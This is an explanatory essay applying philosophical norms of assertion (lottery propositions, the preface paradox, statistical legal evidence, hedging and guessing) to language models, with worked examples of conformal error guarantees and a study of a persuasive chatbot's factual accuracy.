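Examiners could test more closely for knowledge by asking each question several times in different words and giving the point only if every answer is correct. This would catch most dates that a model guessed correctly by luck. It would not settle whether a very high probability is ever enough for knowledge, which philosophers dispute in the case of lottery tickets.

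A higher penalty doesn't limit answers to what the speaker knows either. Suppose that café clocks are right 99% of the time. The customer who reads 4.35 from the stopped clock has no sign that anything is wrong, so he can answer even under a penalty of 90, which sets the threshold just below 99%. He earns the point even though he doesn't know the time.

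## Lottery tickets, statistical evidence and guaranteed error rates

A scoring rule depends only on how likely an answer is to be right, but ordinary speakers seem to care about something else too. Suppose you hold one of 20 million lottery tickets, only one of which can win. You may say that your ticket will almost certainly lose, but it seems improper to say flatly, "It will lose." Now suppose you read in the morning paper that the Bulls beat the Knicks. Newspapers sometimes swap two teams' scores, and DeRose (1996), in *Knowledge, Assertion, and Lotteries*, thinks such a misprint is much more likely than a win on your ticket. Yet if somebody asks whether the Bulls won, you can properly answer, "Yes, they did."

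Philosophers call claims like "This ticket will lose" lottery propositions. They are very probable, but only on statistical grounds, and they are improper to assert. "My ticket lost" is just as improper when the organisers have drawn the winner but not yet announced it, so the impropriety doesn't arise because the future is open.

### Why not say "Your ticket will lose"?

Williamson's explanation is that the speaker doesn't know the ticket will lose. As McKinnon (2012) reports in *Reasonable Assertions*, Williamson's evidence is that "You don't know that!" is a decisive reply to "Your ticket will lose", but not to "It's highly likely that your ticket will lose". This holds however many tickets there are. Williamson concludes that high probability alone is never enough for knowledge, and so never enough for assertion. It can be enough for action, though. If only one chocolate in a large pile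 would make you ill, you can reasonably eat one from the pile, even though you don't know that it's safe and shouldn't say that it is.

Kvanvig (2009), in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, defends his justified-belief norm against this argument. His norm also forbids lottery assertions if the odds alone never supply the kind of justification it requires. In that case, the example gives no reason to prefer Williamson's norm. McKinnon similarly concludes that a speaker who relies only on the odds lacks adequate reasons.

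Douven and Lackey have a harder task because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their norms permit lottery assertions, so they need another explanation of why these assertions are improper. Lackey can use her additional rule against misleading people, since anyone who hears "Your ticket will lose" will assume that the speaker has inside information. Weiner defends his truth norm with much the same explanation.

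But a speaker can correct that false impression by saying "I have no inside information, but your ticket will lose", and the assertion still sounds wrong. A defender of Douven's norm could instead deny that it is rational to believe a ticket will lose. If it were rational to believe this of one ticket in a thousand-ticket lottery, it would be rational to believe it of each ticket, which seems to lead to the belief that every ticket will lose. Some philosophers accept that each belief is rational but deny that it is always rational to combine them.

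Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, gives an example of what a listener might object to. Bert holds 5 of the 100 tickets in a lottery. Alfred tells him, "I know you are going to lose," and suggests that he throw his tickets away. If Bert does so and then learns that Alfred was relying only on the odds, which Bert already knew, he can complain even if he would have lost. Thomson explains that Alfred invited Bert to rely on his word and implied that he had some guarantee about this particular lottery. She is discussing the words "I know", but a flat assertion also invites reliance.

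### What a newspaper adds

DeRose's own explanation is that you would believe your ticket was a loser even if it was the winner, but if the Bulls had lost, the newspaper would probably have reported it and you would have believed they lost. He offers this as an account of when people seem to know things, not as a definition of knowledge.

He also rules out simpler explanations, such as the common view that the important difference is that some ticket has to win. If a billionaire gives numbered tickets to a million people and then draws a number from 100 million, there is a 99% chance that nobody wins, but the ticket-holders still can't say flatly that they have lost.

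DeRose then changes the newspaper example to resemble a lottery. A new printing process reduces mistakes overall but reverses every result in one of the more than a million copies of each edition. Readers who know about this will still say "The Bulls won". But they can't say "Mine isn't the faulty copy", because they would believe that even if they were holding the faulty copy.

Thinking about probabilities doesn't make the assertion improper either. In another example, a friend reminds a newspaper reader that newspapers make mistakes and that his grounds are only probabilistic, then asks who won. "Yes, they won" is still a good answer if the question was about the Bulls. A chatbot's unhedged answers therefore don't become improper just because its developer has published an error rate.

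*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher 2012) compares two lottery players who are equally likely to have lost. One holds a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning and has heard nothing about the draw. The other had a one-in-a-thousand chance but has checked her numbers against the newspaper, which leaves a one-in-a-million chance that she won. Only the second player seems to know that she lost.

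If any risk of error made a claim a lottery proposition, people could flatly assert almost nothing. McKinnon discusses Hawthorne's observation that a healthy person who says "I won't have a heart attack in the next five minutes" is rather like someone holding a ticket in a huge lottery where the prize is a heart attack. Similarly, "My car is in the driveway" has a small risk of being false once the speaker turns away from the window, because the car could be stolen. An account of the difference between lottery propositions and ordinary claims has to identify what the newspaper provides that the odds don't.

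### The blue bus

Courts face the same problem. In 1941 a bus forced a driver in Winthrop, Massachusetts, into a parked car and didn't stop. Nobody could identify the bus, but only one company ran a regular line on that street. The courts refused to hold the company liable, although a civil claim is supposed to succeed if it is more likely true than false.

Martin Smith's *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* discusses this case and a simplified version, in which a bus causes harm, there are no witnesses, and the Blue Bus company owns 90% of the buses in the area. It seems unjust to hold the company liable on that basis. But a court would accept the word of an eyewitness who said the bus was blue, even if she was less than 90% reliable. Lawyers call evidence like the market share "naked statistical evidence", and philosophers disagree about what it lacks.

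Thomson thinks the market share lacks a causal link to the accident. A witness's testimony can have one, because the bus's being blue would explain why it looked blue to the witness. Evidence can also concern a cause of the accident, such as a drunken party the company gave for its drivers that evening. The market share is neither an effect nor a cause of this bus's being blue. Some statistics pass Thomson's test. If a firm's workforce differs sharply in racial composition from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the difference and the firm's rejection of a particular applicant.

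Enoch and colleagues appeal to sensitivity, an explanation close to DeRose's. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. If another company's bus had caused the accident, Blue Bus would still have owned 90% of the buses and the court would still have found it liable, whereas a decent witness would probably have said something else.

Smith objects that testimony can fail both tests and still be a proper basis for a verdict. Suppose the witness has a secret grudge and would have blamed Blue Bus whatever she saw. A court with no reason to suspect this may rely on her. Statistical evidence can also be sensitive without being good enough to support a verdict. In his example, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and only one has paid. Joe is carrying one, which he took on impulse when he noticed the looting. If he hadn't stolen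 it, he would have gone home without a television and there would have been no evidence against him. But a court shouldn't convict him just because 99 of the 100 were thieves. Blome-Tillmann's *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* also gives counterexamples to both accounts.

Smith's alternative is normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, the claim would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. If the witness is wrong about the bus, there must be some explanation, such as a lie or a misleading logo, but if the bus wasn't blue despite the market share, it was simply one of the other 10% and no explanation is needed. A court can apply this test to the evidence in front of it without first deciding what happened.

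Evidence can give normic support even when it has a number attached. In one American case, a court held the rental company Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo. Hertz owned 90% of such trucks, but Smith suggests that the logo still gave normic support. His account has trouble with DNA evidence, however. If police find a suspect only by running a sample through a database, the match could be a coincidence that needs no special explanation. Courts have convicted people on little more than such a match, and Smith accepts that one could treat this as a reason to reject his standard.

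Moss (2018), in *Probabilistic Knowledge and Legal Proof*, argues that a degree of confidence can itself be knowledge. She holds that a civil court must be more than 50% confident that the defendant is liable, and that this confidence must amount to knowledge. The account needs a further reason for rejecting the market share as proof of liability, since 90% confidence seems to be the right response to it. One candidate is that a court must take seriously the possibility that this accident is an exception.

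Legal practice varies, so it doesn't settle the dispute. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) points out that courts accept purely statistical evidence in some lawsuits over exposure to harmful substances.

Enoch and colleagues also doubt that knowledge should matter to the law for its own sake. They imagine choosing between two legal systems for your children. One convicts people only when the court knows they are guilty, and the other is less philosophically respectable but convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the more accurate one. They defend courts' suspicion of statistical evidence by appealing to incentives instead. If a company had to pay because of its market share, driving carefully would not protect it in court.

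### How to guarantee an error rate

Engineers can put a guaranteed limit on a model's errors by using conformal methods, which set a cut-off from the model's performance on questions with known answers. With 99 such questions and a 10% limit, a simple version works as follows:

1. **Calibration set.** Collect 99 questions like the ones users will ask. Have the model answer them all, and record its confidence signal each time.
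2. **Score.** Give each question a score of 0 if the model was right. If it was wrong, the score is the model's confidence in its wrong answer.
3. **Cut-off.** Put the scores in order, starting with the smallest. Since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. **Use.** Answer a new question only if the model's confidence is above the cut-off. Otherwise abstain.

To prove this, we can rank the new question's score together with the scores of the other 99. If nothing distinguishes the new question from the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The system gives a wrong answer only when the new score is above the cut-off, which puts it among the ten highest, so the chance of a wrong answer is at most 10 in 100.

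The assumption that the questions are interchangeable in this way is called exchangeability. If it holds, the standard method succeeds between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) of the time, where α is the error limit and n is the number of calibration questions (*Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, 2026). Here that is between 90% and 91%.

The 10% limit applies to the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, and abstentions count as successes. Suppose the model got 59 of the 99 calibration questions right and 40 wrong. The scores are 59 zeros followed by 40 confidence levels, so the 90th smallest is the 31st lowest of the wrong answers. That leaves nine wrong answers above the cut-off. If 45 of the right answers are also above it, the system would answer 54 questions and get nine of them wrong. That is one in eleven of all the questions, but one in six of those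 it answered. A system that abstained on 90% of questions and got all the others wrong would also satisfy the guarantee.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied these methods to the choice between answering and saying "I don't know". Their system kept its error rate within the chosen limit. It abstained much less on questions with long answers than systems that measured confidence by the model's word probabilities, and performed about as well on short trivia questions.

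*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) gives separate guarantees for how often the model answers and how often those answers are correct. The second guarantee is closer to what a user wants to know. With this method, an average of 75.0% of the model's answers were correct across six sets of questions, more than with any of the methods it was compared with.

### Guarantees for longer answers

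A biography of the landscape painter might contain a dozen claims, some of them false. Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024, deletes the claims that don't meet a confidence cut-off. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains how the method sets this cut-off. The method splits each calibration response into separate claims and gives each a confidence level. The response's score is the lowest cut-off that would remove all of its false claims.

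Suppose the model has 90% confidence that the painter was born in 1931, 60% that she taught in Paris and 50% that she lived in Cornwall. If only the claim about Paris is false, the response scores 60%. A cut-off just above that would delete the false claim about Paris, but also the true one about Cornwall. Once the system has its scores, it chooses the cut-off as before. With a 10% limit, at least 90% of the edited responses should contain no false claims.

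*IntroConformal* (2026), which deals with descriptions of images, instead limits the average share of claims that the image doesn't support. With a 10% limit, every ten-claim description could contain one error, whereas under Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee, nine responses in ten should contain none.

A filter can meet its target by deleting nearly everything. How much it keeps depends largely on how well the system can tell true claims from false ones, as *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) notes. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) favours whole responses in which the model has high confidence, rather than cutting claims out afterwards. Its method stayed close to the chosen level of factuality and produced more useful text than filtering did, especially when the claims depended on one another.

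### An average is not a promise about one answer

These guarantees hold on average over questions. Suppose a system receives 900 questions about famous painters and 100 about obscure ones, and gives wrong answers to 2% of the first group and 80% of the second. That makes 18 + 80 = 98 wrong answers to 1,000 questions, which is within a 10% limit. But someone who asks only about obscure painters will get a wrong answer four times out of five.

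*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) warns that an average can hide weaker protection for some groups, and extends its method to calibrate each group separately. Each group then needs its own calibration questions. With a 10% limit, it needs at least nine, because with eight the formula would use the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist. A developer can calibrate for questions about obscure painters, and perhaps about obscure Norwegian painters, but not for a single birthday that nobody has checked.

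The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 questions, the true error rate will often be a few percentage points above or below 10%, depending on which questions the developer collected. If users begin asking about sculptors instead, exchangeability may fail, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

### Does the guarantee license a flat answer?

If the model's confidence is above the cut-off and it says, "She was born on 14 March," the guarantee alone doesn't entitle it to say so. The proof doesn't require the confidence signal to be related to the truth, so the guarantee would hold even if the signal were a random number. With a random signal, the system would have to withhold many good answers, but it would stay within its error limit. Passing the cut-off therefore doesn't show that this answer has any connection to this painter, so the guarantee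 is the same kind of evidence as Blue Bus's market share.

The guarantee does support a claim about the method, such as "This system gives wrong answers to no more than about 10% of questions like yours." Even "This system's answers are right 90% of the time" is too strong, unless the guaranteed error rate is a share of the answers given rather than of all the questions asked.

Nor does the guarantee make a flat answer improper. DeRose's readers can report the score even though they know that some copies are faulty, because the paper is still a source of information about the game. So the model's right to say "14 March" depends on how it arrived at the date. (A paper that got one result in ten wrong might not be good enough for knowledge either, so a 10% limit may be too loose in any case.)

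A language model's answers should arguably be treated like lottery assertions, because the model learns which words tend to follow others. If someone asks for the nationality of a little-known painter with a Dutch-sounding name, it may say "Dutch" because most painters with such names were Dutch, and it would have said the same if she had been Belgian.

The opposing argument is that models also learn particular facts from particular records. The model may have learned the painter's birthday from a good biography. If the painter had been born on another day, the biography would probably have given that date, and so would the model. The model chooses its words by their probability, but DeRose's reader can also think in probabilities while reporting what is in the paper.

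Both descriptions could fit the same model on different questions, and its overall accuracy won't reveal which applies. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 painters with Dutch-sounding names were Dutch, and compare a model that relies on names with one that recalls individual records but makes mistakes 10% of the time:

| | Right about the 900 Dutch painters | Right about the 100 others | Overall accuracy |
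|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on names | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| Recalls records | 810 | 90 | 90% |

Both models could meet the same 10% guarantee without ever abstaining. They differ only on the exceptions, so a developer should test them there. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model on texts that differ only in the painter's birthday and see whether their answers differ in the same way.

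The mistakes also differ in how they can be explained. A wrong date taken from a page about the painter's namesake has the sort of explanation that Smith expects when testimony is wrong. But if the model called a Belgian painter Dutch because of her name, there is nothing to explain beyond her being one of the hundred exceptions.

Developers can run such tests more easily than courts can. Smith complains that nobody can tell whether the evidence against Joe is sensitive without already deciding whether he is guilty, but a developer can test a model on painters whose nationalities are on record. The difficulty returns when the model is asked a new question. Tests may show that it relies on records 95% of the time, but that is another statistic, and the developer still needs some sign of whether the model is relying on them for this answer.

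Enoch and colleagues' choice between legal systems suggests a reason not to worry when a model relies on names. If relying on names gave 95% accuracy and recalling records gave 90%, a user who simply wanted the fewest errors should prefer the model that relies on names. But instead of stating its answer flatly, that model could say that the painter was probably Dutch, because most painters with such names were. This keeps the extra accuracy, and a user who has reason to think the painter was unusual will know to check.

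## Errors that are bound to occur across many assertions

A model that is right about 95% of painters' nationalities will almost certainly get at least one wrong in a hundred answers. People who write long books are in a similar position, and some admit it. In the preface to his *Introduction to the Foundations of Mathematics* (1952), Raymond Wilder thanked his colleagues and took the blame for "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* notes that the book's 1982 reprint has three pages of corrections.

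Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, drew a puzzle from Wilder's apology. An author has checked each claim in her book and believes every one. Readers found mistakes in her earlier books, so she also has good reason to believe that at least one claim in this book is false. Each of these beliefs seems rational, but they can't all be true. Makinson tentatively answered that each belief is rational but the whole set is not. He admitted that this has an unwelcome consequence, since the author would have to give up a belief to make the set rational and has no idea which one.

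### What the norms permit her to write

Any factive norm forbids at least one sentence in the book, because either the preface is true and some other sentence is false, or the preface itself is false. The author breaks the knowledge norm and the truth norm somewhere, but she can't tell where. In *Epistemological Ambivalence*, Williamson discusses the same problem for a knowledge norm of belief. He points out that all her beliefs come from habits that normally produce knowledge, so dropping any of them would mean going against a good habit. The false sentence looks like a blameless violation.

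The reasonable-belief norm can permit every sentence, including the false one and the preface. But it forbids joining all the book's claims with "and" into one sentence, because she has strong evidence that the combined sentence is false.

The preface raises another difficulty for the knowledge norm. Suppose the author knows that she has asserted something she doesn't know. The norm should let her say so, but her admission can be true only if she has broken the norm elsewhere. Rosenkranz (2021), in *Problems for factive accounts of assertion*, explains that Williamson deals with such cases by judging permission one proposition at a time. The admission is then permissible because she knows it is true, even though she broke the norm in another assertion.

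Rosenkranz thinks this separates the judgments too much. He describes a man who knows that he will falsely claim an election was stolen whenever anyone near him mentions his rival's name. To report this habit, the man would have to say the name, which would trigger the false claim. If each proposition is judged separately, the report is permissible even though it leads directly to an impermissible assertion.

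Rosenkranz prefers a rule against asserting something when one is in a position to know that one doesn't know it. Under this rule, the author may write each sentence, because she can't identify the ones she doesn't know, but she may not assert them all as one long sentence. The drawback is that this rule isn't factive either, so she doesn't break it by asserting a false sentence if she had no way of detecting the error.

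### From each claim to all of them

The principle at issue is that if one may assert p and may assert q, one may assert "p and q". Applied repeatedly, it implies that if each of the book's thousand assertions is permissible, so is a single assertion of them all. Philosophers use the name "agglomeration" for the corresponding principle about rational belief. Henry Kyburg rejected it in 1961 because it conflicts with the idea that a high probability is enough for rational belief.

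Clarke's *Preface Writers Are Consistent* describes a game, invented by Richard Foley, that shows why one might give up the goal of avoiding every error. Nine of ten cups have a pea underneath, and a player wins $1 for each correct prediction and loses $1 for each wrong one. The best strategy is to say "pea" every time, which guarantees one mistake and a profit of $8. If the player could leave out one cup at random, she would avoid the mistake only one time in ten, and her average profit would fall to $7.20.

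Listeners do not normally assume that someone who makes a series of claims is also claiming to have made no mistakes. Clarke imagines Jennifer, a historian who has just finished a lecture series. Professor Socrates accuses her of arrogance because, having asserted each claim, she must think she has made no errors. She replies that she never said that, and that she is sure she has made some errors but has nothing to retract. Her reply seems reasonable. Clarke concludes that her beliefs are consistent because the context changes between the lectures and the question about errors. Even someone who rejects that conclusion can agree that Jennifer never asserted that all her claims were right.

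The main reason to keep the principle is that people reason by combining claims. Adler's detectives, for example, combined each other's statements without allowing for any added risk. If a speaker may accept every premise of a valid argument and still reject the conclusion, it is hard to explain why valid arguments should persuade anyone. Hong (2023) recalls in *Prefaces, Knowledge, and Questions* that Saul Kripke would exclaim "Oh no, I've just committed the fallacy of logical deduction!" after giving a faultless argument, to mock the rejection of a similar principle about knowledge.

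Defenders of the knowledge norm can keep the principle, because anyone who knows all the claims can deduce that they are all true. But Hong raises a problem, which he illustrates with a book and which also applies to a list of birthdays. Suppose a model gives ten painters' birthdays and an infallible examiner announces that exactly one is wrong. If the model knew the nine correct dates, it could work out by elimination which date was wrong. It can't, so it didn't know all nine, however good its sources were.

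If two or three mistakes were to be expected, the announcement was good news because it made each date more likely to be right. Hong finds it implausible that such news could destroy knowledge, which counts against the reply that the model knew more before the announcement. He concludes that people know much less than they think, although he argues that "she knows it" can still be true of each claim in a suitable conversation. The knowledge norm would then forbid asserting some true and well-supported sentences as well as the false one.

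A compromise is to let speakers combine a few claims but not many. *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) partly rehabilitates the principle of combining claims as a "lossy" rule. Probability theory offers one way to measure the loss, because the chance that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. If ten claims each have a 0.1% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are true is at least 99%, whether or not the errors are connected. With a thousand such claims, the sum reaches 100% and no longer guarantees any chance that all of them are true.

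### How fast errors accumulate

If claims are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another no more or less likely, the chance that all of them are true is the reliability of one claim multiplied by itself once for each claim:

| Reliability of each claim | 10 claims all true | 100 claims all true | 1,000 claims all true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
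| 95.7% | 64% | 1% | practically 0% |

If an author makes 1,000 independent claims, each with a 99.9% chance of being true, her book will contain one error on average and has a 63% chance of containing at least one.

The last row uses a figure from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). In the study, 1,500 adults in the UK talked to a chatbot instructed to win their support for a policy, mainly by presenting facts and evidence. An automated fact-checker found 12,681 checkable claims in 1,448 of the conversations and rated 95.7% of them accurate. That is about 8.8 claims per conversation, so if errors were independent, about 68% of these conversations should have contained no inaccurate claims. In fact, 1,081 of them, or 75%, contained none.

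Part of the difference comes from errors occurring together. The 545 claims that failed the check came from only 367 conversations, whereas about 463 would have been affected if errors were independent. Accuracy also varied by topic, from 83.5% on the worst policy issue to 99.3% on the best.

Variation in length also raises the share of error-free conversations, because short conversations are especially likely to have no errors. If errors were independent, 69% of conversations would be error-free if half had 4 claims and half had 14, compared with 67% if they all had 9. This effect probably accounts for only a few percentage points.

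Clustering can have a much larger effect in a long book. Suppose the 1,000 claims come in groups of ten, each group drawn from a single source and either entirely right or entirely wrong. With the same 99.9% reliability, the chance that the book has no errors rises from 37% to 90%. The average number of errors is still one, but any book with errors has at least ten.

All these figures depend on what counts as accurate. The fact-checker, a version of GPT-4o with web search, scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted scores above 50 as accurate. Exactly 284 claims scored 50. Moving the cut-off changes the prediction for whole conversations dramatically:

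| Scores counted as accurate | Claims counted as accurate | Error-free conversations predicted by independence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 97.9% | 83% |
| More than 50 | 95.7% | 68% |
| 90 or more | 70.0% | 4% |

The last row is too harsh, since a score of 85 does not prove that a claim is false. In an earlier study that used the same procedure, the automated accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. This is good agreement overall, but the ratings could still differ on particular claims. The checker's mistakes also accumulate. If it wrongly failed 1% of true claims, it would fail at least one claim in nearly 9% of conversations containing nine claims, all true.

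### "This system can make mistakes"

A standing notice of this kind under a chatbot's answers is similar to Wilder's preface, but the word "can" makes it weaker. Makinson separates his puzzle from an earlier one about remarks such as "I believe that there is a train at 10.15, but I could be wrong". Like such a remark, the notice can be true even if every answer is correct. A closer match to Wilder's preface would be "About one in four of these conversations contains an inaccurate claim", which the fact-checker's ratings would support for the persuasive chatbot.

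An admission of fallibility is a hedge when it is attached to a single claim, as in "It's gate 42, but I could be wrong". The standing notice doesn't weaken each claim in this way, just as Jennifer's admission doesn't withdraw any of her claims about history. If the notice did, a developer could hedge every flat assertion by printing a single line at the bottom of the screen.

The notice might still affect how confident readers should be, depending on what they expected. Someone who thought the system never made mistakes should become less confident. But someone who expected 43 errors in 1,000 claims should become more confident in each claim after learning that there was only one error. If the notice doesn't give a number, the second reader can't tell whether to become more or less confident.

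Readers also can't tell from the notice which claim to doubt, because the same words appear under right and wrong answers. Suppose an answer contains nine claims and one is wrong. A reader who takes the notice seriously can check all nine, or trust all nine a little less. If she trusts them all less, she becomes too doubtful about the eight true claims and may still believe the false one.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest why a notice about mistakes might have little effect, although they did not test one. Some participants saw a prominent label reading "AI-generated content". The chatbot raised their support for its policy by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 12.6 points for people who saw no label. Nearly 98% of those who saw the label remembered it, but they had probably learned little from it, since almost everyone in the unlabelled group also realised they were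 talking to an AI chatbot. Users who already know that chatbots make mistakes might ignore a reminder for the same reason.

Another group saw the label and a warning that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion, and they could read those instructions. The chatbot's effect on them fell to 6.3 points, so people evidently respond to a warning that gives them new information. However, 95.2% of the chatbot's claims to this group were rated accurate, so if the warning made people doubt its claims, they mostly doubted accurate ones. The experiment can't confirm this because it measured support for policies, not belief in particular claims.

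### Judging claims, answers or the policy

A norm for a speaker that makes thousands of assertions could apply to each claim, each whole answer, or the policy that produces the answers. Correcting errors requires judging single claims, as Wilder did in the list of errata. But a developer can't reasonably demand that no claim ever break the norm. To have a 99% chance that 12,681 independent claims were all true, the chatbot would need an error rate below one in a million. Any current model would have to say almost nothing to come close to that rate.

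Williamson offers a way to judge the policy separately. A belief that falls short of knowledge is a local failure. A system fails globally if it is too prone to produce such beliefs or too prone to produce no beliefs at all, so constant silence is also a fault. In the preface case, a system that works well globally is guaranteed to fail locally somewhere. Carter, in *Collateral Conflicts and Epistemic Norms*, calls this a local "sacrifice" that good general dispositions unavoidably require.

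This suits a chatbot well, as long as a good policy doesn't count as a defence of each claim the chatbot makes, because the false ones still need correcting.

Getting the whole answer right matters most when people rely on all its parts together. A traveller following directions with nine turns will get lost if one is wrong, but someone reading nine facts about a landscape painter can still use the other eight if one is false. At 95.7% reliability, nine independent claims are all true 67% of the time, which is far too low for directions but may be tolerable for a biography. Conformal guarantees likewise limit either the rate of answers containing any error or the rate of false claims.

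Judging whole answers also rewards a system for saying less. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot made about two checkable claims per message, nearly three times the average in the earlier study they took its instructions from. For three-quarters of answers to be free of errors, each claim must be about 91% reliable in answers with three independent claims and about 97% reliable in answers with nine.

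Cutting a nine-claim answer to three claims would raise its chance of being error-free from 67% to 88%. Someone who had asked only for the painter's birthday would lose little from the cut. But if they had asked for her life story, and the system couldn't tell which claims were doubtful, the cut would remove about 22 accurate claims for every inaccurate one.

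## Hedges, conjectures and guesses

A system that doubts one of its claims can hedge it instead of cutting it. "She was probably born in Bergen" gives a reader more information than silence and, unlike "She was born in Bergen", signals that the claim may be wrong. Without hedges, a speaker who didn't know something would have to stay silent or pretend to know it. Van Elswyk, in *Hedged testimony*, calls this the silence/deception dilemma, and cites research that found people hedging every fifteen seconds in some settings.

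### What a hedge weakens

*Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) sorts hedges by what speakers use them to convey. Speakers use attitudinal hedges to report a weak state of mind, as in "I think it's gate 42" or "It's gate 42, if I'm not mistaken". They use evidential hedges to indicate weak evidence, as in "Apparently it's gate 42" or "Perhaps it's gate 42". "Frankly, it's gate 42" isn't a hedge, because "frankly" doesn't weaken the speaker's commitment to the claim.

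"Probably" can change either what a speaker claims or how firmly she claims it. If somebody asks, "Who probably left the party?", the answer "Jane probably left" is a claim about probability, and the speaker fully commits to it. If the question is "Who left the party?", the same answer is a claim that Jane left, and "probably" weakens the speaker's commitment to it. "That's false, only Jack left" is a good objection to the answer to the second question but irrelevant to the answer to the first. So when a passenger asks a chatbot which gate to go to and it replies "Probably 42", it has pointed her to the wrong gate if the flight leaves from 43, even if 42 was the most likely gate.

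Benton and van Elswyk argue that a hedge specifically avoids presenting the speaker as knowing. "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did" sounds fine, while "Jane, I believe, left the party; indeed, I know that she did" is odd, because a speaker who knew would have had no reason to hedge. In *Hedging in discourse*, van Elswyk explains this by saying that a plain statement presents the speaker as knowing unless she overrides that default. The examples support this view, but a further argument is needed to establish a rule that she must know what she asserts.

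### Conjecturing, asserting and guaranteeing

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turri treats conjecturing, asserting and guaranteeing as different acts and ranks them on a "credibility index" by how much credibility each requires. Asserting always requires knowledge, conjecturing requires less and guaranteeing requires more. When a speaker needs more or less credibility in a conversation, she performs a different act, and the standard for assertion stays the same. A clerk who is sure of the gate can say "It's 42", and one who remembers it vaguely can say "My guess is 42". A passenger with a tight connection may want a guarantee.

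The knowledge norm needs some distinction between hedged statements and outright assertions. If "Jane, I guess, left the party" were an assertion that Jane left, the norm would forbid anyone who was only guessing to say it, yet such a speaker does nothing wrong. Goldberg has suggested that hedged statements might be assertions "by courtesy", which listeners accept because the speaker is trying to help. Benton and van Elswyk reply that a speaker who announces that they are breaking a rule still breaks it.

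McKinnon counts conjectures and guarantees as kinds of assertion and holds them all to one flexible norm, which requires the speaker to have supportive reasons. This avoids the need for a separate speech act for every degree of confidence. But if a weak reason is enough to assert something, it is hard to see why a speaker with only a weak reason would hedge.

### What a hedge requires

Van Elswyk proposes a single rule for flat and hedged statements, the positional norm. It requires speakers to be in whatever epistemic position they present themselves as being in:

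| The speaker says | The norm requires that |
|---|---|
| "It's gate 42" | she knows it is |
| "It's gate 42, I think" | she thinks it is |
| "I guess it's gate 42" | she guesses it is |
| "It's probably gate 42" | it is probable for her |
| "It's possible that it's gate 42" | it is possible for her |

When "probably" is a hedge, as in "It's probably gate 42", van Elswyk requires only that the gate be probable for the speaker. The knowledge norm requires her to *know* that it is probable when the probability is itself the topic, as in an answer to "What are the odds?" The two standards differ in borderline cases. As the traveller backs away from the departures board, she will reach a point where 42 is still barely probable on what she can see, but she can't know that it is. The positional norm lets her say "probably" there.

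The requirement for "I think" is weaker in another way, since people can think things for bad reasons. Carlos, who had a hunch that the Paris flight left from gate 24, could have said "I think it's gate 24" without breaking this norm. The norm is hard to apply to a chatbot because people disagree about whether chatbots think anything. It is easier to test whether a model uses "probably" correctly. If fewer than half of the answers it marks "probably" turn out to be right, it is misusing the word.

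"I believe" raises a puzzle for philosophers who hold that people should believe only what they know. If they are right, anyone who says "I believe it's gate 42" is committed to knowing it, so the hedge shouldn't weaken the claim. Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle conclude that belief doesn't require knowledge. Lauffer (2024), in *A Defense of Knowledge Norm Parity*, replies that conversations often call for a particular kind of knowledge. Someone who has disliked every tomato-based drink he has tried may know that Bloody Marys are disgusting, but if he has never tasted one, he shouldn't flatly say so when asked how they taste. Because he lacks first-hand knowledge, he can say "I believe they're disgusting" instead. The reply works less well for "I believe it's gate 42, but I don't know", where the speaker denies having knowledge of any kind. On Lauffer's view, she is admitting to a belief she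 shouldn't have, yet she sounds reasonable.

### Good guesses

Guessing has rules too, although a good guess can be more likely wrong than right. Dorst and Mandelkern describe a student with offers from four law schools. Among past applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. "Yale" is a good guess about where he will go, and so is "Yale or Harvard". "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is a strange guess, although its 70% chance of being right is nearly twice that of "Yale".

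Ben Holguín proposed two principles that fit these judgments. Optionality lets a guesser name as many or as few of the possible answers as she likes. Filtering requires that if she names one answer, she also names every likelier one. The guess "Yale, Stanford or NYU" breaks Filtering because it leaves out Harvard.

Dorst and Mandelkern explain both principles by the trade between accuracy and informativeness. In their model, a false guess is worth nothing and a true one is worth J^s, where s is the share of the possible answers that it rules out. J is a number of at least 1 that represents how much the guesser cares about being specific. The expected value of a guess is therefore its probability times J^s:

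| Guess | Chance of being right | Value if J = 2 | Value if J = 5 | Value if J = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 38% | 0.64 | 1.27 | **3.59** |
| Yale or Harvard | 68% | 0.96 | **1.52** | 3.04 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 88% | **1.05** | 1.32 | 1.86 |
| One of the four | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yale, Stanford or NYU | 70% | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.48 |

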